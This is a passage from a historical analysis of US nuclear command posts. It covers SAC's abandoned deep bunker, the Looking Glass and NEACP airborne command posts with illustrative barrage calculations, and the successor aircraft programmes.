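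Atomic Skies suggests that the Pentagon had also come to see a surprise attack as less likely. If war came only after a long crisis, a president would have time to reach an aircraft, which would be safer than the bunker once it had left its base. This explanation is speculative, but the project did depend on the assumption that warning would be short, since that was when the bunker had its largest advantage over the aircraft.

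### The support centre for SAC

The Air Force's 1961 plan combined airborne command posts with one deep bunker because the aircraft could not carry all the people and equipment that SAC wanted. The bunker's staff would assess the damage on both sides, work out which forces remained and prepare further attacks, while the aircraft would send the orders. By March 1962 SAC wanted a 40,000-square-foot centre near Pawnee City, Nebraska, about 75 miles from its headquarters. The centre would be 3,500 feet underground, withstand direct hits by 100-megaton weapons and keep about 200 people working for 30 days in complete isolation.

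In April the Air Force Council, a senior advisory board, questioned the idea. It accepted that the centre might survive existing weapons but saw no assurance that it would survive future ones designed to penetrate the ground. It also thought it might be unwise to make the country's strategic response depend on a single fortified place. A study group then looked at mines, ships, submarines, blimps, trucks and transport aircraft, and in July recommended building the bunker after all. To save time and money, it proposed using an existing deep mine near Cripple Creek, Colorado.

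SAC objected that the mine was too far from its headquarters, but moving there would save an estimated $22 million and 15 months, and the Air Force chose it in November 1962. The revised design put the centre 4,100 feet underground to withstand 200-megaton penetrating weapons and allowed it to stay sealed for nine weeks. It also included multiple hardened antennas, dispersed to make communications as likely to survive as the centre itself. Over the life of the project, the estimated cost rose from under $100 million to over $200 million, and the opening date slipped from 1965 to 1969.

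General Power, SAC's commander, had strongly supported the centre in 1961. In March 1963 he told the Joint Chiefs that if the country needed one, it should be at Offutt Air Force Base, SAC's headquarters. Otherwise he preferred long-endurance aircraft. An Air Force panel had already ruled out building at Offutt because of severe groundwater. The Chiefs withdrew their support in April, and McNamara stopped work in May. SAC settled on an all-airborne system built around Looking Glass, the command post it kept in the air at all times.

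That choice avoided the antenna problem of a buried site, but it left SAC's wartime command with little ability to assess damage or track surviving forces. The aircraft could receive, reformat and retransmit emergency messages, but they lacked the staff and computers for much else. SAC had itself delayed work on an airborne computer in early 1962, arguing that the computing belonged in the bunker. Berger records that the Air Force halted the purchase of the airborne computer on 22 November 1963, about a month after the Pentagon took back the bunker's construction money, so SAC lost both places where it had planned to do the work.

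### The revival of 1977 to 1979

The idea of a deep national centre returned in the late 1970s, as planners began to ask how a president could direct a prolonged nuclear war. The National Security Council's *Alternative Concepts for Presidential Successor Support* lists submarines, surface ships, aircraft and land-based systems among the options that studies had considered. A Pentagon communications study found a deeply buried command centre attractive for the years after 1985 because of its performance, survivability and cost. By then engineers were paying more attention to the connection with the surface. The War Zone describes laboratory tests they ran on tunnels and on boreholes for armoured communications cables before an underground nuclear test called Diablo Hawk.

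In 1977 the Army Corps of Engineers set up an office to work on a deep replacement for the alternate command centre. The preliminary design had separate underground structures for staff, power, fuel and water, with shafts to the surface and more than three miles of air tunnels. The programme ended in 1979. Almost everything public about it comes from two paragraphs and a picture on a Corps of Engineers website. According to Atomic Skies, the Corps hastily took this material down after someone wrote to ask about the project.

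## Looking Glass: a command post always in the air

SAC began planning an airborne command post in 1958, well before it lost the deep bunker that was supposed to support one. Its headquarters at Offutt Air Force Base, Nebraska, already had an underground command post, but SAC doubted that orders would get out after an attack. The headquarters reached its forces by high-frequency radio, teletype, long-distance telephone and a dedicated alerting system. Jamming, natural disturbances and the after-effects of nuclear explosions could disrupt the radio, and the other systems ran over leased lines with no protection against blast. Hardening thousands of miles of line would have cost more than the Eisenhower administration was willing to spend.

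In September 1958, SAC sent Air Force headquarters a formal requirement for a better system. The plan that followed combined an airborne command post and radio relay aircraft with hardened low-frequency stations, spare landlines and rockets that could broadcast orders.

Two years later the Winter Study Group, a panel of Air Force and civilian consultants, advised against a strategy of firing as soon as warning came, because the warning might fail or be false. It wanted a command system that could survive an attack, so that nobody had to make a snap judgment.

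### From ground alert to continuous flight

On 1 July 1960 SAC put five KC-135 tankers and a headquarters team on 15-minute ground alert at Offutt. SAC's flight-qualified generals, except the commander and his deputy, took turns leading the team. The general on duty could raise the alert level, pass on the go code, and launch bombers under "positive control", which meant they would attack only if they received a further order. He could take over the commander's duties only if he could reach neither headquarters nor the numbered air forces, the large commands directly below it.

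By 2 February 1961 SAC had ordered the aircraft up without notice 42 times, taking an average of 11.4 minutes from order to takeoff. If the missile warning radars gave their full 15 minutes, an average launch would leave 3.6 minutes to get clear. At 450 knots the aircraft could fly 27 nautical miles in that time, or somewhat less allowing for the climb. This was probably enough, but only if the warning was prompt and the crew was no slower than average. A missile from a submarine near the coast could arrive before the aircraft took off, but an aircraft already in the air needed no warning.

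Early in the trial, Air Force headquarters authorised SAC to plan continuous flights. On 1 February 1961 it told General Power to start them as soon as possible, and they began two days later. President Kennedy took office in January 1961, so he could not have ordered the flights in January 1960, as some veterans claim. They may have meant January 1961, but Wainstein and colleagues name only Air Force headquarters as the source of the order.

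### The aircraft and its relays

Crews called the aircraft Looking Glass because it mirrored the functions of the underground post, according to Boensch's *The Airborne Command Post System* (2024), a history for the National Park Service. The aircraft, a converted KC-135 later designated EC-135, flew over the central United States with a general and a battle staff of nine.

The staff's jobs are best documented for the end of the aircraft's career. The Federation of American Scientists' *EC-135, Looking Glass* lists an adviser on the war plan, an intelligence officer, and specialists who kept count of the remaining weapons. One sergeant had to know the exact format and wording of the messages that would set off an attack. Logistics officers looked for surviving bases where returning bombers could land, refuel and reload.

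Because one aircraft could not reach everyone, SAC put reserve command posts on 15-minute ground alert at the headquarters of its numbered air forces and converted B-47 bombers into radio relays. Together they would form an airborne chain linking Washington, SAC and the missile fields. By June 1963 this Post-Attack Command Control System had 17 EC-135s and 36 EB-47 relay aircraft. In March 1965 SAC replaced the EB-47s with EC-135s, which had more room and could stay up longer, and reduced the fleet to 14 command posts and 18 relays. Boensch reports that in an emergency these aircraft had takeoff priority over aircraft carrying nuclear weapons.

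The network was still incomplete during the Cuban missile crisis. SAC scattered its B-47 bombers to civilian airfields, which made the bombers harder to destroy, but serious delays in setting up mobile links between those fields and Looking Glass made them harder to command for a time.

### When the general took over

Under the trial rules, the general could act on his own authority to protect the force only after verifying that the SAC commander, the deputy and the commanders of the numbered air forces were all unable to act. This was a weakness because verification could take a long time with half the telephone system gone.

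In December 1964, SAC changed the procedure so that the general automatically became acting commander if the aircraft lost contact with SAC's ground command system and its crew observed a nuclear detonation over headquarters. Requiring both made a mistake less likely, because a broken circuit alone would not put him in charge. As acting commander, he could put the forces on their highest readiness and act to save them from destruction.

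He still needed an order to attack. The rule let him send the forces to war when he received a valid execution message from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, without waiting to find out which of his superiors had survived. Looking Glass therefore did much to solve the problem of a dead SAC commander, but it did not address the death of the president. If no one entitled to order retaliation survived in Washington, or none could get a message out, Looking Glass could have survived without ever receiving an order to attack.

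### Launching missiles from the air

By 1964 SAC had more missiles than bombers on alert, and most of the missiles were soon Minuteman ICBMs in underground silos. Each Minuteman squadron had 50 missiles and five underground launch control centres, any two of which could launch all 50. In the mid-1960s engineers found that the centres were unexpectedly vulnerable to ground shock, and Soviet missiles were becoming more accurate. An attacker might be able to disable a whole squadron by destroying its five centres rather than its 50 silos.

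SAC's answer was the Airborne Launch Control System, which let a missile crew on an aircraft send the launch command by ultra-high-frequency radio. A crew first launched a Minuteman this way on 17 April 1967, from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California.

Accounts differ on whether the system needed surviving crews on the ground. Wainstein and colleagues write that the aircraft needed the cooperation of at least one surviving launch centre. According to Boensch, the airborne crew could take over if the ground crews were dead or gave them access. Boensch's version fits the purpose of a backup better, since the aircraft would have been needed most if all five centres were destroyed.

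The radio link required a direct line of sight, and an aircraft could handle only one missile squadron at a time. SAC expected that a single command post flying from one missile wing to the next would need several hours, perhaps through fallout and further explosions. It therefore spread the work over several aircraft. Boensch describes the arrangement after April 1970, when SAC formed a dedicated squadron for this work at Ellsworth Air Force Base.

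| Aircraft | Alert position | Missile fields covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Looking Glass | In the air over the central United States | Whiteman, Missouri |
| Launch control aircraft 1 | On the ground at Ellsworth, South Dakota | Ellsworth; F.E. Warren, Wyoming |
| Launch control aircraft 2 | On the ground at Minot, North Dakota | Malmstrom, Montana |
| Launch control aircraft 3 | On the ground at Minot | Minot; Grand Forks, North Dakota |
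| West Auxiliary Command Post | On the ground at Ellsworth | Spare, and backup to Looking Glass |

Only one of the six fields had its assigned aircraft in the air at all times. The other five depended on aircraft that had to take off before the warheads arrived, so continuous flight protected the command post much better than it protected the ability to launch missiles from the air.

From 1967, SAC kept six Minuteman missiles that carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. The Looking Glass crew could load an order into one and launch it, and the transmitter would broadcast the go code to most of SAC's bases.

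### What Looking Glass could not do

An EC-135 had about 900 square feet of floor, and radios took up much of it. Without the deep support centre, the crew had no larger staff on the ground to do the analysis. Budget cuts had also reduced the Air Force's 1963 request for research on airborne automation from $20 million to $1 million.

SAC acknowledged to the Joint Chiefs that Looking Glass could survey damage in the United States but not in allied or enemy countries, that it had very little ability to assess the enemy's remaining targets, and that its staff could not process information on which weapons either side had left. It also lacked the long-distance radio links needed to direct forces overseas or receive their strike reports. The Joint Chiefs concluded that national leaders would not have "continuous, knowledgeable, and effective command and control" once the first orders had gone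 out.

SAC was asking for a bigger aircraft at the time, one that could carry a staff of 30 to 40, so it had reason to stress the old one's shortcomings. But the basic limits were physical, because ten people with paper records could not replan a nuclear war while it was going on. SAC's request eventually led to the Boeing 747 command post.

### What a barrage would have taken

The barrage formula from the first section gives a rough idea of how much protection the aircraft had in flight. The figures here are illustrative and do not come from any war plan.

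Suppose the attacker knows where the aircraft was ten minutes before the warheads arrive. At 450 knots it may now be anywhere within 75 nautical miles. If a warhead destroys an aircraft within 3 nautical miles, the attacker needs about

(75/3)² = 625 warheads.

A one-megaton explosion at ground level produces 3 psi of overpressure at a distance of roughly three nautical miles, by Snyder's approximation. A missile fired from a submarine could plausibly arrive in ten minutes. If an ICBM takes 30 minutes, the aircraft could be anywhere within 225 nautical miles of its position at launch, and it would take 5,625 such explosions to cover that area.

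Now suppose that the aircraft always circles in the same area, 30 nautical miles in radius, and that the attacker knows this. The number falls to

(30/3)² = 100 warheads,

and it stays there however long the missiles take to arrive. Flying faster does not help either. The aircraft may have been moving for hours, but for the purposes of a barrage it has gone nowhere.

Both totals are too low for a careful attacker, who would add a fifth for overlap and, with missiles that are 70 percent reliable, send two to each point. These changes raise the totals to about 1,500 and 240.

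Bigger warheads help the attacker. An 8-megaton warhead covers four times the area of a one-megaton warhead, so the basic figures drop to about 156 for the free-flying aircraft and 25 for the one in the known orbit. Allowing for overlap and two missiles per point raises the 25 to about 60. WSEG's 1960 calculations, which used the same yield and reliability, had put the requirement for Raven Rock at two to six missiles. Even the aircraft in a known orbit would therefore have taken at least ten times as many missiles to attack as the bunker.

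Whether the Soviet Union had enough missiles for such an attack depended on the year. At the time of the Cuban missile crisis it reportedly had about 75 ICBMs, so using 60 of them against a single aircraft would have made no sense. Ten years later it had many times that number, including heavy missiles with very large warheads.

### WSEG Report 179

WSEG returned to the subject in Report 179, dated 26 April 1972. The report covered the whole family of airborne posts, including those of the president and the overseas commanders, and it listed six weaknesses:

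1. The aircraft on ground alert had 15 minutes to take off, but all their bases were within 13.8 minutes' flight of places from which Soviet submarines could fire the SS-N-6 missile.
2. The posts' radio transmissions were distinctive, and enemy aircraft could home in on them.
3. Air defence radars did not fully cover the south-central United States, so an enemy aircraft could get through undetected.
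4. The wartime orbit of Looking Glass was relatively small, which might make a barrage attractive.
5. The operating procedures of the Navy aircraft that relayed orders to missile submarines in the Atlantic made them easy to track.
6. The radio links between posts in the United States and posts overseas were unreliable in a nuclear war.

Crews would have had less than the full 13.8 minutes, because they could not respond until someone had detected the launch and given the order. The coastal radars that watched for submarine missiles became fully operational only in 1971 and gave between three and seven minutes' warning. SAC's average of 11.4 minutes in the 1960 trial would have been far too slow. Such an attack could have destroyed most of the reserve posts, relays and launch control aircraft on the ground, leaving Looking Glass in the air without much of its network.

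Continuous flight addressed the first weakness for the one aircraft that practised it, but not the second and third. These worked together because a post has to transmit to be useful, and a bomber or fighter that picked up the signal could follow it without knowing the orbit in advance. This threat mattered mainly in a long war, since bombers would have arrived hours after the missiles. It mattered much less for a post that only had to pass on the go code.

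The small orbit looks like the easiest of the six weaknesses to fix. Looking Glass had to stay within radio range of its relays and the missile field it covered, but an aircraft at 30,000 feet has a line of sight of about 210 nautical miles to the ground. In the illustrative case, widening the orbit from 30 to 90 nautical miles would raise the basic barrage from 100 warheads to 900. Fixing the other weaknesses WSEG raised required new radios, new radars or more warning. The Pentagon expected the larger aircraft it had on order to correct some of the weaknesses, but not all.

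### The end of continuous flight

The last continuous flight ended on 24 July 1990. An Air Force article on the Federation of American Scientists site (1998) lists the decision among the changes that came with the end of the Cold War. That is the most likely explanation, since no new technical study seems to have prompted it. The only advantage of continuous flight over ground alert was protection from an attack with almost no warning, which seemed much less likely by the summer of 1990 than it had in 1961.

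Keeping Looking Glass in the air was expensive. U.S. Strategic Command's 2011 fact sheet, *E-6B Airborne Command Post (ABNCP)*, reports that crews flew more than 281,000 hours without an accident. Keeping one aircraft up from February 1961 to July 1990 accounts for about 258,000 of those hours. The rest presumably came from overlaps at each handover and from other flights, perhaps including some after 1990. Near the end of the EC-135's service, the mission had seven battle staff teams, plus flight crews and mechanics. Neither the fact sheet nor Boensch's history gives the cost of the operation, but JJ Gertler, an analyst at the Teal Group consultancy, told Breaking Defense that Looking Glass later moved to a Navy aircraft because the Air Force could not afford to keep its dedicated jets flying.

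After July 1990 Looking Glass spent most of its time on ground alert and flew at irregular intervals. The irregular flights kept some of the benefit of continuous ones, because an attacker striking without warning could not count on catching the aircraft on the ground. If it were in the air a quarter of the time, for illustration, such an attack would have a 75 percent chance of catching it there. An attacker able to watch the runway, however, could wait for it to land. In September 1991, after President George H. W. Bush took the bombers and half the missile force off alert, the three launch control aircraft and the western reserve post stood down too.

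### The Navy takes over

The Navy already had a similar mission called TACAMO, for "Take Charge and Move Out". Its aircraft relay orders to submerged missile submarines through a very-low-frequency antenna, a wire about five miles long that trails behind the plane. Between 1989 and 1992 the Navy bought 16 E-6A aircraft, based on the Boeing 707 airliner, for this mission. It then converted them to E-6Bs by adding battle staff positions and the airborne launch system. Meridith (1998), writing for Strategic Command, reported that officers aboard an E-6B launched a Minuteman III from Vandenberg on 24 June 1998, the first such launch from a TACAMO aircraft. The E-6B took over Looking Glass on 1 October.

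One aircraft could now reach submarines, bombers and land-based missiles, which saved money and simplified the chain of relays. It also made two missions depend on one small fleet of 16 aircraft. These are now old and hard to maintain, and for years the Navy also had to use them to train pilots.

The two missions are separating again. In December 2024 the Navy awarded Northrop Grumman a $3.5 billion contract to develop the E-130J, a version of the C-130J transport, for TACAMO alone. The Navy accepted the first airframe, which still needs its mission equipment, on 15 October 2026, according to Seapower Magazine's *Navy accepts first C-130J-30 for next-generation TACAMO fleet* (2026). Singsit (2026), in *Northrop Grumman wins $1.1bn US Navy contract for E-130J test aircraft*, reports a further $1.13 billion in November for three test aircraft and spares.

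TWZ's *Navy ‘Doomsday Plane’ Fleet To Almost Double In Size With New E-130Js* gives the planned total as 31 E-130Js at $732.8 million each, including development, or about $22.7 billion in all. Congress's audit office has warned that the aircraft may not be available as often as the Navy requires. Contractors are having to lighten the communications equipment to fit it into the airframe.

The E-130J, a turboprop, will fly lower and slower than the E-6B. A barrage against an aircraft three-quarters as fast would need only 56 percent as many warheads. But the E-130J can use many smaller airfields that the E-6B cannot. As TWZ points out, this makes it harder to target on the ground and gives it somewhere to land after the main bases are gone. Since aircraft on ground alert are most vulnerable before takeoff, having more places to wait may well protect it better than extra speed would.

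The Air Force has not chosen a successor to Looking Glass. It announced the first steps towards one, called Looking Glass-Next, on 9 December 2025. In January 2026 General Stephen Davis, the head of Air Force Global Strike Command, confirmed in an interview for TWZ's *New E-4C Doomsday Plane Could Take On Airborne ICBM Launcher Role* that the mission now belonged to the Air Force. He said the mission might get its own aircraft or share the E-4C, the Air Force's planned 747 command post. The Air Force once tested the missile launch system on an earlier 747 and decided that using those aircraft for Looking Glass would cost too much. Congress has told the Air Force to consider the C-130J as well.

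Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Starting to Ramp Up Development of New NC3 Aircraft* reports that the Air Force requested $65 million for the project in fiscal year 2027 and projected $409.5 million for 2028. The service planned to settle its buying strategy by September 2026. The Navy has promised to continue the Looking Glass mission until the Air Force can take over, and it will retire the E-6Bs only as the E-130Js enter service. Operational testing of the E-130J will not begin before June 2033.

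## The president's airborne command post

Looking Glass always had a general aboard who could take over from the SAC commander. The National Emergency Airborne Command Post (NEACP) used the same type of aircraft, but it waited on the ground for the president, who lived and worked about 11 miles away. Wainstein and colleagues judge that NEACP was potentially the most survivable of the four national command posts once in the air and away from likely targets. However, the president might not have been aboard.

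### The plan of 1961

In January 1961 General Thomas White, the Air Force chief of staff, proposed keeping a KC-135 on round-the-clock alert at Andrews Air Force Base, Maryland, for the president and his advisers. The Air Force said the aircraft could board a presidential party, take off and be orbiting outside the Washington target area within 15 minutes. It would then serve as a command post until leaders could set up a better one on the ground.

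The president would have to reach Andrews by helicopter. Eisenhower had set a precedent during a military exercise, when he became the first president to fly in a helicopter. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *July 13, 1957*, an Air Force major picked him up from the White House lawn and flew him a short distance to a remote command post.

The plan's fifteen minutes was about all the warning the missile radars were expected to give, so it left no time to spare. In 1963 McNamara's office was less optimistic and allowed 20 to 25 minutes for taking off and getting clear.

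The Joint Chiefs approved a trial in March 1961, and the alert began on 19 February 1962 with an aircraft borrowed from SAC. By the end of the year NEACP had three aircraft of its own, later designated EC-135s, and the Air Force called the operation Night Watch. Sturm writes that one aircraft stood ready to take off within 15 minutes, carrying a team from the battle staffs that also took turns at Raven Rock. A second could follow within an hour, and the third trained crews or underwent maintenance.

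The first aircraft could stay up for at least 15 hours without refuelling, and later improvements raised this to 20. Planners expected NEACP to last about ten days with a presidential party aboard by alternating between the air and the ground. They assumed that the crew could keep finding airfields with fuel and an intact runway. The models delivered in 1966 could also refuel in flight, which reduced the need to land, but the tankers that refuelled them needed airfields too.

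### Following the president

NEACP's main radio link to the ground was a station at Waldorf, Maryland. The system had to work wherever the president traveled, so in 1962 the Air Force added radio vans in Massachusetts, South Carolina and Florida to cover the routes Kennedy's aircraft used most. After his assassination, the Air Force moved two vans to Jackson, Mississippi, and Austin, Texas, to suit Lyndon Johnson's travels. It later put another in Kentucky to fill a gap in coverage. Whenever a president went beyond the range of these stations, the Air Force flew in another van.

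The presidents showed less interest in the aircraft. Robert Hopkins, a former Air Force reconnaissance pilot writing for The War Zone, found no record that Kennedy or Johnson ever visited or flew in one. Richard Nixon was the first president to fly in one, on 11 May 1969, on a trip of just over two hours from Florida to Andrews. The cabin had no windows and few comfortable seats, and it carried a battle staff of 15.

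During the flight the staff ran Nixon through a mock attack, with intelligence briefings and interruptions to make it realistic. His aide H. R. Haldeman called it "pretty scary" in his diary and wrote that it had shown Nixon how limited his options would be if the Soviets seemed to be launching an attack, and how weak the retaliation would be.

Jimmy Carter flew on NEACP in February 1977 and Ronald Reagan in November 1981, and both received briefings on what it could do. In 1982 the Pentagon invited Vice President George H. W. Bush to fly on it during a command exercise called Ivy League, but he declined. These ordinary journeys and planned events familiarised presidents with the aircraft but did not test whether a president could get from the White House to Andrews with missiles on the way.

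A president might also choose not to leave Washington. In 1962 an interagency committee on the survival of the presidency conceded that moving a president out of the city in a crisis would be almost impossible. A White House aide explained that the closer an emergency came, "the more necessary is it for the President to be in Washington". The aircraft also drew political criticism. In 1972 Senator William Fulbright asked how it would have looked if Churchill had taken off in a plane during the Second World War instead of staying to encourage his people. Two years later an article in the *Washington Monthly* called the aircraft Nixon's "flying Führerbunker".

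### The case for a bigger aircraft

The Air Force and the Pentagon argued for more than a decade about the size of the aircraft, while the problem of boarding went unsolved. In October 1962 the Air Force asked for five VC-137s, a larger type based on the Boeing 707 airliner. McNamara refused in December 1963 and instead funded better engines and equipment for the existing type. The modifications to the three NEACP aircraft could cost no more than $2.5 million and included accommodation for the president and a private intercom. The Joint Chiefs complained that McNamara had overlooked the larger aircraft's endurance, electrical power and room for growth.

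In 1964 SAC formally proposed a much larger command post for itself, and the Air Force began working on a common design that would also serve the president and the overseas commanders. The first candidate was the C-5A, a giant military transport then under development. It had about 3,500 square feet of floor space, compared with 900 in the EC-135. The extra room would allow a battle staff three or four times as large, a satellite terminal, and computers that could track the surviving weapons and match them to targets.

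The argument for this came from flexible response, the doctrine of fitting retaliation to the attack. A president would need to know the attack's size, its targets and perhaps the enemy's intent, and he might have only 15 to 25 minutes to find out.

The chairman of the Joint Chiefs told the secretary of defense in a memorandum that the airborne posts existed either to carry out a single fixed war plan, which the EC-135s could already do, or to assess an attack and choose a response, which only a bigger aircraft could do. He blamed the Pentagon's research directorate for slow progress and suspected that it was confused about which of these the country wanted. Wainstein and colleagues suggest that the two sides differed less than he thought.

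Others questioned the price, the mission and the equipment. They also asked whether it could ever make sense for national leaders to leave their usual offices for an aircraft with limited facilities and endurance.

A harder problem for the advocates was where the staff would get its information. The EC-135 carried summaries of the important data and relied on the Pentagon and Raven Rock for the rest, and the computers on a larger aircraft would still have needed up-to-date reports from outside. The worldwide High Heels exercises had repeatedly shown that the volume of messages designed for peacetime or crisis use would quickly overwhelm the command system in a war. A review for the Nixon administration warned that leaders would probably not know enough about an attack to be confident of choosing the right response. It also found that the United States had no way to obtain, within a week,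 accurate reconnaissance of the targets it had struck.

An aircraft with 20 hours of fuel would have had to refuel or land many times before those pictures arrived. A bigger staff could have made better use of whatever information survived, and a direct satellite link would have helped the staff get more of it. But limited floor space was only one reason the EC-135 could not have been used to manage a war, and probably not the main one.

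The 747's size would also have left it fewer places to land after an attack that destroyed the main bases, because a loaded 747 weighs more than twice as much as an EC-135 and needs a long, strong runway. The problem was still unsolved when *U.S. and Soviet Strategic Command and Control* (Lippold, 1989), a thesis on how the two countries would direct a long nuclear war, recommended developing a survivable way to support command aircraft over the long term. Lippold acknowledged the criticism that preparing for a long war diverted money from things that would matter more in a short one, such as hardening bunkers, but thought planners still had to prepare for the worst case.

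### From seven aircraft to four

The C-5A was late, expensive and politically controversial, and in 1971 the Pentagon chose the Boeing 747 instead. Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense, ordered seven, with the first to arrive in 1975. The new aircraft, the E-4, was supposed to replace both NEACP and Looking Glass.

That plan was soon cut back. In July 1975 James Schlesinger, by then secretary of defense, cancelled the seventh aircraft and, because of cost overruns, put off a decision on two others. A month later he assigned duties to the remaining four. One would be in the air at all times for SAC's commander, one would stand ground alert for the president in a crisis, one would back up both, and one would train crews. Hopkins considers this schedule unrealistic, and it does seem to leave no room for breakdowns.

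Carter cancelled the two deferred aircraft three days after his flight in February 1977, calling them expensive and unnecessary. SAC had led the campaign for a bigger aircraft since 1964, but its Looking Glass command post continued to fly in EC-135s. The four 747s went to the presidential mission, but their extra floor space did not solve its passenger problem.

### The trip to Andrews

The table shows an estimate of how long a president would have needed to reach safety in the late 1970s, counted from the moment of launch. It combines published figures with assumptions that mostly favour the president.

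| Step | Minutes | Running total | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Satellites detect the launch | 1 | 1 | Wright and Fetter's figure for an attack today |
| Officers assess it and reach the president | 3 | 4 | The fastest case in the same timeline |
| The president walks to a waiting helicopter and boards | 2 | 6 | Assumption |
| The helicopter flies 11 miles to Andrews | 7 | 13 | Inferred from Sturm's 30 minutes for the 50 miles to Raven Rock |
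| The president boards and the aircraft takes off | 3 | 16 | Assumption, with the engines already running |
| The aircraft gets 8 nautical miles away | 2 | 18 | Assumption, at an average of 250 knots |

A single one-megaton explosion at Andrews would produce 3 psi at about three nautical miles, so eight nautical miles is a comfortable distance. It would not be enough if the attacker also aimed warheads at the airspace around the base. Adding the ten minutes that McNamara's office allowed for escaping a 50-megaton weapon would bring the total to 26 minutes.

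Hopkins estimates that an SS-N-6 missile fired from a Soviet submarine would reach the White House in six to ten minutes. In the table, the president is just getting into the helicopter at six minutes, and at ten he is a little over halfway to Andrews, between two places that the Soviets would very likely be attacking. The Joint Chiefs' internal history of nuclear command, as summarised by Burr, mentions the danger that nuclear explosions would destroy the president's helicopters as well as NEACP.

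Better organisation could not have closed the gap. Even if the walk, boarding, takeoff and escape took no time, the warning and the helicopter flight would together take 11 minutes. The times in the table also hold only if a helicopter is always waiting outside with its crew aboard and the satellites detect the launch. In 1978 the satellites were detecting only about 60 percent of missile launches.

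The aircraft might not have escaped either. It was on 15-minute alert, so a submarine-launched missile could have arrived before a crew at normal readiness took off, even without waiting for the president. WSEG had listed the same weakness in its 1972 report on all the airborne posts.

An ICBM attack gave the president a better chance. If the warheads arrive 30 minutes after launch and he leaves for the helicopter at the fourth minute, he is clear 14 minutes later, with 12 minutes to spare. But he would be leaving before ground radars confirmed the attack and before anyone finished briefing him. In Wright and Fetter's timeline, a president can deliberate until about the seventeenth minute. If he stayed in the White House until then, he would be clear at the thirty-first minute, about a minute too late. He could save time by deciding on the way, if the helicopter's communications worked and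 he was willing to order a nuclear attack over them.

### "But not both"

The Defense Science Board reached much the same conclusion in 1978. It called the arrangements for the survival of the National Command Authorities (the president and the secretary of defense) "critically deficient" and found that a president in Washington could command or try to escape, "but not both".

The finding undercut planners' assumption since 1961 that a president would command from NEACP. In the first several minutes of a surprise attack, when he had to decide whether to retaliate, going to the aircraft would interfere with commanding. He would have better communications if he stayed at his desk, but he would be more likely to be killed.

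Other studies of the period found faults in the aircraft itself. SAC concluded that NEACP was vulnerable to electromagnetic pulse and could not be relied on to transmit the president's orders to the forces, so a president who reached Andrews in time to take off might still have been unable to command them.

Carter and Reagan both responded with money and directives. In June 1980 Carter signed Presidential Directive 58, on the continuity of government, which called for protecting the presidency in a nuclear attack and keeping it in contact with the forces during and after the attack. His last budget raised planned spending on command, control and communications to $11.2 billion for fiscal year 1982, and Reagan's request for 1983 exceeded $14.7 billion. These sums covered the whole system, of which NEACP was a small part.

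The President and the Bomb's *A Historical Study of Strategic Connectivity* (1982), a summary of the Joint Chiefs' history, lists an updated NEACP among the results, along with a new Joint Staff directorate for command and communications. By 1980 the warning satellites were detecting 96 percent of launches, which was an improvement because a missed launch meant no warning at all. But even with perfect detection, the timeline above fails against a submarine missile. Early in the Reagan administration, another major Pentagon study found that the command system could not assure an effective initial response to a nuclear attack.

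According to Hopkins, Carter made clear that he would stay in Washington, while Vice President Walter Mondale would board NEACP when the forces reached DEFCON 2, the second-highest level of alert, and take over if Carter died. Hopkins dismisses this as a meaningless gesture because submarine missiles could reach the White House in six to ten minutes. That seems too harsh, because the forces would normally reach DEFCON 2 during a crisis, before any launch, as SAC did in October 1962. Mondale could then have been in the air for hours when an attack came, while Carter stayed in Washington, so together they could have done both of the things that the board said one president could not. The plan would have failed against a surprise attack with no preceding crisis, when Mondale would have been as exposed as Carter.

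### Andrews or the Midwest

The other possible remedy was to move the aircraft. The E-4's normal alert bases came to include Grissom in Indiana and Offutt in Nebraska, about 500 and 1,000 miles from Washington. Crews at these bases have more time to take off before a missile launched from the Atlantic arrives. But a 747 takes about one hour to reach Washington from Grissom and two from Offutt, so a president caught by surprise in the White House could not board it in time.

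Moving the aircraft inland from Andrews was probably a good trade. In a surprise submarine attack, the president could not have reached it at Andrews anyway, and keeping it there mainly gave the Soviets a chance to destroy both with a few missiles. Inland, the aircraft and its battle staff were more likely to survive to find a successor. The move was a disadvantage in an ICBM attack with prompt warning, when a president who left at once could have reached an aircraft at Andrews. In a slower crisis, the Air Force could still send the aircraft to wherever the president was. Hopkins notes that the crew can leave an engine running at places that lack the usual alert equipment.

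The attacks of 11 September 2001 tested the arrangement, although the threat was not nuclear. An E-4B was ready for President George W. Bush at Offutt, where he stopped briefly. A second took off from Andrews soon after the attacks, and a third was flying over the Midwest before long. Bush stayed with his usual aircraft, a VC-25A, even though its communications reportedly caused him considerable trouble and the E-4B's were better.

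### The E-4B and its replacement

The Air Force eventually upgraded all four E-4s to the E-4B standard. In 1994 it renamed the post the National Airborne Operations Center and also assigned it to support the Federal Emergency Management Agency in disaster relief. The post's main purpose is still to give the president or a successor a place to command from if the centres on the ground are destroyed.

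The airframes date from the 1970s, and the Air Force is replacing them with the E-4C. In April 2024 it awarded Sierra Nevada Corporation a contract worth about $13 billion to convert used 747-8 airliners, with work scheduled to run until 2036. The new aircraft will still carry the large staff that the advocates of the 1960s wanted, and will still need long runways.

The Air Force may also use the E-4C fleet for both the president's command post and Looking Glass, as Schlesinger tried to do with four 747s in 1975. The practical question is still how many aircraft the Air Force will buy and how many will be ready to fly on a given day.

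## Command ships, trains and truck convoys

The president's aircraft could not stay up for long. According to The War Zone's *There Were Doomsday Ships Ready To Ride Out Nuclear Armageddon*, even an EC-135 that refuelled in flight would start to run out of engine oil after 72 to 96 hours, and its crew would probably run out of food and water sooner. Ships and trains had more room and could keep going for weeks, and trucks did not need a runway, but all three were much slower than aircraft.

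### How far a slow vehicle can get

Speed matters most once the attacker knows where the vehicle is. The barrage formula, (vt/r)², assumes the vehicle can go in any direction, but a train on a single line can only reach points within a 2vt length of track. Each warhead covers a length of 2r, so the attacker needs only about vt/r warheads. Doubling the time doubles that number instead of quadrupling it.

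The table applies these formulas to one-megaton warheads that arrive 10 or 30 minutes after the attacker last knew the vehicle's position. The speeds are illustrative, except the train's, which comes from a 1960 trial.

| Vehicle | Speed (knots) | Lethal radius (nautical miles) | Warheads after 10 minutes | Warheads after 30 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft | 450 | 3 | 625 | 5,625 |
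| Ship | 30 | 2.3 | 5 | 43 |
| Truck | 43 | 3.8 | 4 | 33 |
| Train | 21 | 3.8 | 1 | 3 |

The ship's radius is based on the assumption that its antennas fail at 5 psi. For trucks and trains, the assumption is that they overturn at 2 psi, the figure the Air Force used for missile trains. The truck's totals are overestimates because roads bend and a truck cannot drive in every direction.

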